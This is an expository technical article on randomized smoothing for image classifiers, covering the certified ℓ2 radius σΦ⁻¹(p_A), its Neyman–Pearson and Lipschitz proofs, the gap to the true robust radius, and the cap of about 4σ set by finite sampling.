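# Limits on the certified radius of randomized smoothing

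## Smoothed classifiers and what a certified radius promises

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It takes an existing classifier, usually a neural network, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added to each, and returns the most common class. A theorem then converts the vote into a distance, called the certified radius, and guarantees that no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call randomized smoothing the most popular method for giving this kind of guarantee. One reason is that it needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks too large for most alternatives.

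With Gaussian noise, the certified radius is in practice at most about four times the standard deviation of the noise. For inputs with many dimensions, the radius certified against some kinds of change becomes very small. These limits come partly from how people compute the radius and may also be partly built into the method, but separating the two causes requires some definitions.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

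A photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel. A classifier receives it as a list x of length d = 3,072. Each number in the list is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 is 1/255.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ chosen so that the classifier returns a different class for x + δ than for x. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Researchers have proposed many defences that seemed to work against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle with a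 proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whatever attack produces it.

The size of a perturbation δ is usually measured by an ℓp norm. For finite p of at least 1, the ℓp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows, and it equals the largest change to any single coordinate.

The choice of norm matters a lot because a classifier can have a respectable guarantee in one norm and a poor one in the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can alter one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps, or 1,000 values by 8. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of the frog, each value moves by fewer than 5 steps. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of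 1.74.

### From base classifier to smoothed classifier

The base classifier, f, is whatever classifier one starts with. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the image receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. In the basic method, σ is the same for every input. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. Suppose that f labels 90% of the frog's noisy copies "frog" and the rest "cat" or "deer". Then g returns "frog" and p_A = 0.9. The output of g depends only on how f labels the noisy copies, not on how it labels the clean photograph.

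At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a typical colour value by dozens of steps and has a total ℓ2 norm of about σ√d, or 13.9 for the frog. The method protects against far smaller perturbations. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ, and when δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.1, no class can gain or lose more than 16 percentage points of the vote, so a class with a large enough lead still wins. This bound holds for any f, however erratic, because it depends only on how much the two clouds overlap.

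Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on p_A. They use that bound in the formula instead of p_A, and the procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. They choose the confidence level so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

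### The radius formula

Cohen and colleagues proved the result that nearly all later work builds on. Suppose that f returns the winning class with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns the winning class at x + δ for every δ whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability to the matching z. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as the probability approaches 1.

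With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A. The normal distribution is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This short form also holds with many classes as long as p_A is above one half, since the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A. The table below applies it to the frog at σ = 0.25. The last two columns convert the radius into brightness steps out of 255.

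| p_A | R in units of σ | R at σ = 0.25 | All of R spent on one colour value | R spread evenly over 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 16 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.320 | 82 steps | 1.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.582 | 148 steps | 2.7 steps |

The certified radius is close to zero when the top class wins only a bare majority of the votes. Raising its share from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 1.04σ to the radius, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 0.76σ, so each tenfold cut in the share of votes for other classes adds less than the one before.

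The short form can give a much smaller radius than the two-probability formula. If f returns "frog" with probability 0.6 and four other classes with probability 0.1 each, the two-probability formula gives 0.77σ, three times the 0.25σ in the table. At p_A = 0.4 with a runner-up at 0.2, it still gives 0.29σ, while the short form certifies no radius. Cohen and colleagues use the short form, which left them only one probability to estimate. It reduced the radius little in their experiments because the votes that did not go to the winner tended to go to a single runner-up. Both versions remain in use. *RRISE* (2026) starts from σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) starts from the version with p_B.

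The theorem assumes nothing about f, but a useful radius requires f to classify heavily noised images correctly. A network trained on clean photographs has no such images in its training data, so the usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists this dependence on noisy training as one of the method's two main limitations.

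### Where the formula came from

The first certificate of this type came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy requires a computation on a database to be random enough that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so the privacy guarantee limits how far a small perturbation can move the average score of any class. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, got a larger radius from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculated the smallest divergence that could change the winning class and compared it with the divergence that a perturbation of a given length produces. Cohen and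 colleagues then replaced both arguments with one based on hypothesis testing, and proved that their radius is the largest that the class probabilities alone can support. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the three radii are about 0.39σ, 1.03σ and 1.28σ, so most of the improvement came from the Rényi argument. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, later showed that differential privacy can also give exactly the formula of Cohen and colleagues, by using a newer definition, f-differential privacy, that allows a more precise analysis of the same noise.

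### What the certificate leaves open

The certified radius is a lower bound on the true robust radius, which is what matters to an attacker. The true robust radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where g returns a different class. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) explain that a valid certified radius can equal this distance but never exceed it. They say people settle for the bound because finding the exact radius of a deep network is very difficult. For the ℓ1 norm it is known to be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

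If the frog has a certified radius of 0.32, no perturbation shorter than 0.32 changes the answer, but it is unknown whether one of length 0.33 does. A small certified radius is therefore not a sign that the classifier is fragile. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a base classifier that ignores its input and returns "frog" 75% of the time. The smoothed version returns "frog" for every image, so its true robust radius is infinite, yet the formula gives a certified radius of 0.67σ.

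Real networks are less extreme, but their certificates also understate their robustness. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images with 1,000 classes. They used images that the classifier had classified correctly and certified at some radius R, and moved each one in small steps towards a higher classification error. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 17% of the images within 1.5R, and for 53% within 2R. These percentages are minimums, because a failed attack does not prove that no successful perturbation exists, and Cohen and colleagues did not try to build the strongest possible attack. The certified radius was therefore within a factor of two of the true radius for about half of the images, and how close it was for the rest is unknown. Six years later, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*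 (2025) still described a notable gap between the robustness that certificates prove and the robustness that attacks find.

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong. The classifier that always returns "frog" gives a photograph of a truck the same label and the same certificate. As Cullen and colleagues point out, an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees only that the wrong answer won't change. The guarantee is also limited to perturbations that are small in the chosen norm, and even a slight rotation of the picture may be too large. Finally, the theorem applies to g itself, but anyone using g sees only an estimate from a finite number of votes. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can sometimes bring the vote close enough to a tie that the prediction procedure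 abstains, even though g's answer has not changed.

A certified radius doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on the full CIFAR-10 test set. With σ = 0.25, it was 77% at radius 0 (ordinary accuracy), 61% at 0.25, 42% at 0.5, 25% at 0.75 and zero at 1.0.

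The 42% is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of ℓ2 norm below 0.5, barring a small chance of sampling error. An attacker would not necessarily succeed on the other 58%. That group includes the 23% of all images that g misclassified or abstained on even without an attack. The remaining 35% were classified correctly but had certified radii below 0.5, and some of them may still be safe against attacks of that size.

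### Four causes of the cap

The cap causes the abrupt fall to zero at a radius of 1.0, which is four times the noise scale. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) likewise puts the largest achievable radius at around 4σ and concludes that larger radii need a larger σ. But the number of samples is only one of four separate causes of small certified radii.

- **Finite samples:** a limited number of noisy copies can never prove that p_A is 1, only that it lies above some number short of 1, so the radius has a ceiling even when every copy receives the same label.
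- **A single probability:** σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has to hold for the least robust base classifier that fits the measured p_A, although, as *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes, adding first- or second-order information about the classifier gives larger radii.
- **Loss of signal:** R grows in proportion to σ only while p_A holds steady, and Li and colleagues already observed that more noise brings more classification errors, which pull the bound back down.
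- **Dimension:** an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, which for the 3,072 values of the frog is about one fifty-fifth of R and for larger images is smaller still.

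## Why one probability certifies exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) and no more

A label-probability certificate uses only how often f returns each class on noisy copies of the input. With two classes, this is a single number, the top-class probability p_A, and the largest radius that can be certified from it is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same within this radius, and that for any perturbation beyond it, there is a base classifier with the same p_A for which g's answer changes. Both proofs use the same simple classifier.

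### The search for the worst-case classifier

Call the two classes A and B, and suppose f returns A with probability p_A > 1/2 on noisy copies of x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖. Then g still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

The probability p_A does not determine where in the input space f returns A. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst-case classifier, the one that returns A least often around x + δ among all base classifiers that return A with probability at least p_A around x. If even this classifier returns A more than half the time around x + δ, then f does too.

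For the frog, this is a search over every region of a 3,072-dimensional space, but it has a simple answer. Let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. Each point that a classifier assigns to A adds to A's vote at x in proportion to the density of X there, and to A's vote at x + δ in proportion to the density of Y. The worst-case classifier gives A a vote of p_A at x and the smallest possible vote at x + δ. It assigns points to A in increasing order of the ratio of Y's density to X's, until A's vote at x reaches p_A.

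That rule is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis testing. In the original setting, a statistician sees one sample and must decide which of two distributions produced it. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test compares the ratio of the two densities with a threshold. The worst-case classifier is the best possible detector of the shift from x to x + δ, where outputting the label B counts as an alarm and the false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A.

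For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

(density of Y at z) / (density of X at z) = exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The product δᵀ(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, multiplied by ‖δ‖. Nothing else about z affects the ratio. Filling up A in order of increasing ratio therefore means starting infinitely far away on the side opposite to δ and sweeping a flat front towards it. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

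H = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)}.

The boundary of H lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The noise along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so X falls in H with probability exactly p_A.

To check that no other region does worse, let S be any region that X hits with probability at least p_A, and let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is at most t inside H and above t outside it. Write S∖H for the part of S outside H, and H∖S for the part of H outside S. The part that S and H share cancels, which leaves

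P(Y ∈ S) − P(Y ∈ H) = P(Y ∈ S∖H) − P(Y ∈ H∖S)
≥ t [P(X ∈ S∖H) − P(X ∈ H∖S)]
= t [P(X ∈ S) − P(X ∈ H)] ≥ 0.

So A is at least as likely at x + δ under S as under H. The same argument works if f's output is partly random.

It remains to count A's votes under H after the shift. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. A's share of the vote is then

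P(Y ∈ H) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Since Φ(0) = 1/2, A is guaranteed a majority exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as the theorem states. At p_A = 0.99, A's guaranteed share falls to 91% after a shift of σ, 63% after 2σ, and 50% after 2.33σ.

The dimension d does not appear in the result because only the coordinate along δ affects the likelihood ratio. With more than two classes, the worst-case classifier has a second half-space at the opposite end for the runner-up, and the same calculation gives the formula with p_B. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) looks for a substitute for certification by sampling that needs less computation, and the certificate it aims to replace still uses Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

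### A second proof, from how fast the vote can change

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same radius in a different way, by following one classifier as the centre of the noise moves. Let v(z) be the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of z, so v(x) = p_A. They show that Φ⁻¹(v(z)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, which means it changes between any two points by at most their distance divided by σ.

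The theorem follows because Φ⁻¹(v) starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and must fall to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0 before g's prediction can change, and that fall requires a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To prove the Lipschitz property, let u be a unit vector and Z a standard normal vector, so that a noisy copy of z is z + σZ. The slope of v in the direction u is 1/σ times the average of Z·u, where copies that f does not label A count as zero. For a given value of v, this average is largest when f labels as A exactly the copies with the largest Z·u. These copies again form a half-space, and the average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(v)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of v is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(v))/σ. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(v) is the slope of v divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(v)), so it is at most 1/σ.

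This version makes it clear why Φ⁻¹ appears in the formula at all. The steepest possible slope of v is 0.40/σ when the vote is tied, but only 0.027/σ when A has 99% of it. A class with a large lead can lose votes only slowly at first. A Lipschitz bound on v itself would have to allow for the steepest slope everywhere, and it could never certify more than 1.25σ, however close p_A was to 1. (Salman and colleagues also derive a cruder bound of that kind, which stops at 0.63σ.)

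*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives another proof of the Lipschitz property, for functions that return any score between 0 and 1. The proof replaces the score with a random yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability equal to the score. This leaves the average unchanged and reduces the problem to the two-class case.

### What the converse rules out

Let R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and let δ be any perturbation longer than R. Let f* be the classifier that returns A on the half-space H for this δ, and B everywhere else. With Gaussian noise added, f* returns A with probability exactly p_A at x and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ. The second probability is below one half because ‖δ‖ > R. So if f* is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier g returns A at x and B at x + δ.

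Someone who knows only p_A cannot tell f from f*. Any certificate that covered δ would be false for f*, so no valid certificate based on p_A alone can cover δ. This holds for every δ outside the ball of radius R, so the certified region can't extend beyond the ball in any direction. Cohen and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 perturbations, because the perturbations one can certify from the class probabilities form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

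The perturbation is fixed first, and a classifier is then constructed to fail on it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any particular f fails just outside R, and most will not.

So p_A alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. g may still be robust beyond R, and further knowledge of f can prove it, as long as that knowledge excludes the half-space. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives a simple case, in which f returns a score between 0 and 1 that is known to be Lipschitz. Such a score cannot jump from 1 to 0 at a boundary, as the half-space does, so the smoothed score changes more slowly and the certified radius grows. Measuring the curvature of f's decision boundary, or f's behaviour under a second kind of noise, can also exclude the half-space.

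The theorem also puts no limit on p_A itself. Salman and colleagues kept the same certificate but trained on images perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 38%, from 22% for Cohen and colleagues' classifiers. All of this gain came from base classifiers whose predictions were more consistent under noise.

### Three classifiers with exact probabilities

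How far R falls short of the true robust radius depends on which inputs f labels B. Three examples cover the range. In each, p_A is known exactly, so none of the shortfall comes from sampling error.

Suppose a linear classifier f returns A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and x lies on the A side at a distance m from the boundary. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so most noisy copies of any point fall on the same side as the point. The smoothed classifier g is therefore identical to f, and its true robust radius at x is m. The top-class probability is Φ(m/σ), so the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m, which is the true radius.

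For a linear classifier f whose boundary is at distance m from the input, the certified radius is m for any noise scale σ. With m = 0.5, p_A is 0.977 at σ = 0.25 and 0.841 at σ = 0.5, but the certified radius is 0.5 both times. The radius matches this distance exactly because a linear classifier is the worst case for an attack that moves straight toward its boundary. Smoothing gains nothing here, because f was already robust to the same radius.

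If the classifier f returns A everywhere, the true robust radius is infinite. The formula also gives an infinite radius, since p_A = 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) = ∞.

The certified radius and the true robust radius differ when g is constant and f is not. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and x = 0, where f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x, B gets 46% of the vote. It gets less at any other point, because an interval of fixed width has the highest probability when the noise is centred on it. So g returns A everywhere, and its true robust radius is infinite. But p_A is only 0.54, which certifies a radius of 0.1, and widening the interval slightly can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero. The certified radius is small because the formula must also hold for a classifier with the same p_A and all of its B labels on one side of x, where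 moving towards them makes B more likely.

Now suppose f returns A inside a ball of radius ρ around x and B everywhere else. This looks much more fragile, since B surrounds A. We use the frog's dimension, d = 3,072, and choose ρ so that p_A = 0.99.

The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², is the sum of d squared standard normal draws, so it follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d, or 3,072, and standard deviation √(2d), or 78.4. Its 99th percentile is 3,257, so ρ is √3,257 σ, or 57.1σ.

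After a shift by δ, whether a noisy copy of x + δ is classified as A depends on its distance from x. The square of this distance, divided by σ², follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared normal draws whose means are not all zero. Its mean is d + ‖δ‖²/σ², and it depends on δ only through ‖δ‖²/σ², so the direction of the shift makes no difference. A loses its majority when the median reaches 3,257, which happens at ‖δ‖²/σ² = 186, or ‖δ‖ = 13.6σ. The true robust radius is therefore 13.6σ, almost six times the certified radius of 2.33σ.

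| Length of the shift | A's vote under the half-space | A's vote under the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| σ | 91% | 99% |
| 2.33σ | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5σ | 0.4% | 98% |
| 10σ | 0% | 85% |
| 13.64σ | 0% | 50% |

Both classifiers give B 1% of the vote at x, but the half-space puts all of B's votes in the direction of the attack, while the ball spreads them evenly over all directions. In high dimension, a noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed δ, so adding δ lengthens it only slightly. A shift of 13.6σ moves a typical noisy copy only about 1.65σ further from x.

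The gap widens with dimension. The percentile that fixes ρ exceeds d by about Φ⁻¹(p_A)√(2d), and ‖δ‖²/σ² has to make up that difference, so the true robust radius is roughly

σ (2d)^(1/4) √Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which grows like d^(1/4). An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at that size the ball's true robust radius is about 36σ. The certified radius is still 2.33σ, because p_A is still 0.99.

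The ball is an artificial example, but real networks may have a similar property. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines this property as f returning the right class for essentially all noise vectors below some length, and finds that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may have it for a significant share of inputs.

### How much slack real networks have

The three examples show that the true robust radius can be anything from R to infinity, so only experiments can determine how large it is for a trained network. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed its answer for 17% of certified images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

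If the region that f labels correctly were a ball, the true robust radius at ImageNet's dimension would be more than ten times R for any p_A that 100,000 samples can establish, and no attack within 2R could succeed. The successful attacks therefore show that, for at least 53% of the images tested, the region must be much closer in shape to the half-space, at least in the direction that the attack found.

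The failures are harder to interpret because the attack was weak. At each of 20 steps, it moved the image in the direction that most increased the average loss over 1,000 noisy copies, where the loss on one copy is −log of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Cohen and colleagues say that this average is not the quantity an attacker cares about. Salman and colleagues explain that a few copies with very low probabilities can dominate it.

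Suppose one perturbation lowers the right class's probability to 10⁻¹⁰ on a tenth of the copies and leaves it at 0.9 on the rest. The average loss is 2.4, but the right class still wins 90% of the vote. Another perturbation lowers the probability to 0.4 on every copy. With two classes, this changes g's answer, but the average loss is only 0.92. An attack that maximizes the average loss would therefore choose the first perturbation, which leaves g's answer unchanged. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives losses of 0.21 and 0.92, so their attack would choose the second. Using this kind of attack on the same ImageNet images would probably raise both the 17% and the 53%, which would reduce the estimate of the slack.

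*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* also gives evidence of some slack, using a test for noise drawn uniformly from a ball instead of from a Gaussian. If the one-probability certificate is exact at an image, then the top-class probability must fall as the ball gets larger. On CIFAR-10, this probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that the certificate was too small for those images. The test doesn't measure the size of the gap, and the result may not carry over to Gaussian noise.

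Results from Salman and colleagues give a rough idea of how much certified accuracy is lost to slack in the certificate. They ran their stronger attack on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and measured the accuracy that remained at each radius, counting abstentions as errors. Apart from those abstentions, this accuracy is an upper bound on what any certificate could have proved for those classifiers. Their own retrained classifiers had higher certified accuracy under the ordinary one-probability formula than the older classifiers had under attack. For those networks, better training raised certified accuracy more than removing all of the slack would have.

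## How the number of noise samples limits the radius

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has no upper limit. The cap of about 4σ comes from estimating p_A with n noisy copies of the input. The largest radius that n copies can certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the accepted chance of a false certificate. For the usual n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 3.81σ.

### The certification procedure

Cohen and colleagues guess the winning class, A, from 100 noisy copies and then count the number k of n = 100,000 new copies that f labels as A. In the radius formula, they replace p_A with a lower confidence bound computed from k and n.

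The count uses new copies because A was chosen for getting the most votes among the first 100, so its share of those votes tends to overstate p_A. A wrong guess does not invalidate the guarantee, because the wrong class will almost never get enough of the new votes to push the bound above one half, and the procedure will almost always abstain.

The lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the top-class probability is p, the chance of getting k or more votes for A out of n shrinks as p shrinks. The bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α. It therefore exceeds the true p_A in at most a fraction α of runs, whatever p_A is. If A wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, close to the 2.33σ that an exact p_A of 0.99 would give. If A wins 990 of 1,000 votes, the bound falls to 0.976 and the radius to 1.98σ.

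Abstentions are fairly common. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) report that at σ = 0.25 the procedure abstained on 8.6% of images and misclassified 16.6%. Sampling error probably explains few of these abstentions, because with 100,000 copies it matters only when p_A is between 0.5 and about 0.505. The larger cause is the short form of the radius formula, which certifies nothing when p_A is 0.5 or less.

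The procedure is also slow. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 hours.

### The sampling ceiling

The best possible outcome is that f labels all n copies A. If p_A = p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for this case, p = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that the procedure can return is

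σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Even a classifier that returns A everywhere, whose true robust radius is infinite, gets no more than this.

Cohen and colleagues call α^(1/n) the tightest bound they know of, and no rule based only on the n votes can beat it. Suppose a rule returned a higher bound L whenever all the votes agreed. If a classifier's p_A lies between α^(1/n) and L, its votes all agree with probability p_Aⁿ, which is more than α. Each time they do, the rule returns a bound that is too high, so it is wrong more often than α allows.

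| Noisy copies n | Bound on p_A if all agree | Sampling ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

The table uses α = 0.001. Each tenfold increase in n adds less to the radius ceiling than the one before because the normal distribution has a thin tail. For large n, the bound α^(1/n) is about 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so the share of votes that might still go to other classes shrinks like 1/n. The probability that a normal draw exceeds z shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). Equating these two quantities gives a radius ceiling of about σ√(2 ln(n/ln(1/α))). This approximation is somewhat too high at practical values of n, but it gives the correct growth rate of √(log n).

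The radius grows so slowly with the number of noisy copies that large multiples of σ are impractical to certify. By the exact formula, certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, though Cohen and colleagues put it at roughly 100,000. Certifying 5σ takes 24 million. Doubling the usual ceiling to 7.62σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies, or about 2,600 years for a single CIFAR-10 image at the speed above.

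Accepting a greater risk of error doesn't raise the ceiling much either. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling is 3.64σ at α = 0.000001 and 3.91σ at α = 0.01. The only way to raise it substantially without much more computation is to increase σ, which has its own drawbacks.

### Why certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero

Graphs of certified accuracy against radius slope down gradually and then fall straight to zero. Súkeník and colleagues call these falls "certified accuracy waterfalls". With σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000, the fall comes at a radius of 0.95, so Cohen and colleagues were bound to measure a certified accuracy of zero at 1.0. The height of the curve just before the fall is the share of test images for which f labelled all 100,000 copies correctly. These images all receive the same certificate, though some may have true robust radii only slightly above 0.95 and others much larger ones.

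Súkeník and colleagues isolate this effect with a linear base classifier, for which σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals the true robust radius when p_A is known exactly. Any shortfall must then come from sampling. They set σ = 1, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 and move the input away from the boundary. The certified radius follows the distance at first but stops growing once the distance reaches roughly 4. The table below shows typical values, calculated from the Clopper–Pearson bound.

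| Distance to the boundary (true radius) | Expected votes for the other class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,866 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 135 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.81 |

Up to a distance of 3, sampling reduces the radius by less than 3%. The reduction is 24% at a distance of 5 and 62% at 10. The relative loss is also large very close to the boundary. At p_A = 0.51, the certified radius is only about half the true one, but the absolute loss is small because the true radius is just 0.025σ.

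Sampling therefore explains the cap near 4σ but not the smaller radii that most images get. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with a certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 2σ, and at that size 100,000 noisy copies give nearly the same radius as infinitely many would.

### Using fewer samples with the same guarantee

The formula for the ceiling also gives the fewest copies that can certify a given radius. At α = 0.001, the minimum is 40 copies for a radius of σ, 301 for 2σ, and 5,114 for 3σ. Certifying only a modest radius can therefore take much less computation, at least on images where f is very consistent.

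Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured how much the average certified radius shrinks with fewer noise samples. They used the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and kept α = 0.001, so each certificate is as reliable as before. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.385 with 10,000 samples, 0.319 with 1,000 (17% smaller) and 0.203 with 100 (47% smaller). On ImageNet with the same σ, the corresponding reductions were 30% and 56%.

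Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that n copies give a fraction of about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the radius that infinitely many would give, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The rule predicts a loss of 16% at n = 1,000. But it assumes that p_A is not close to 1, so it does not cover images near the ceiling. For an image with p_A = 0.9999, the exact radius is 3.72σ and the ceiling at n = 1,000 is 2.46σ, a loss of at least 34%.

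Better statistical methods can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however long sampling continues, so the procedure can stop as soon as the votes determine whether an image is robust at the radius of interest. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that on CIFAR-10 this cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 and changed certified accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points at any radius.

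The same 2024 work shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious and gives an optimal version that uses an extra random draw. This version is the one exception to the argument that no rule can beat α^(1/n), because its bound depends on the random draw as well as the votes. The standard construction of such a bound raises the median ceiling at n = 100,000 only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

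### Methods that change the guarantee

Three methods from 2026 certify a new input with either one run of a network or a few dozen. None of them keeps the original guarantee, which holds separately for every input.

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how often f would output each class on noisy copies of it. Let q_A be the surrogate's prediction for the top class. This prediction may be too high, so the method subtracts a safety margin δ and certifies a radius of σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ). To choose δ, the method estimates p_A by ordinary sampling for each image in a held-out set, then picks a margin at least as large as the surrogate's overestimate on all but a fraction γ of those images.

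The resulting guarantee is an average over inputs. For a random new image, the radius is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the error rate of the sampling on the held-out images. The main experiments set β + γ to 0.25, so up to a quarter of the radii could be too large, compared with 0.1% in the usual procedure. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it does not cover images that an attacker has already altered.

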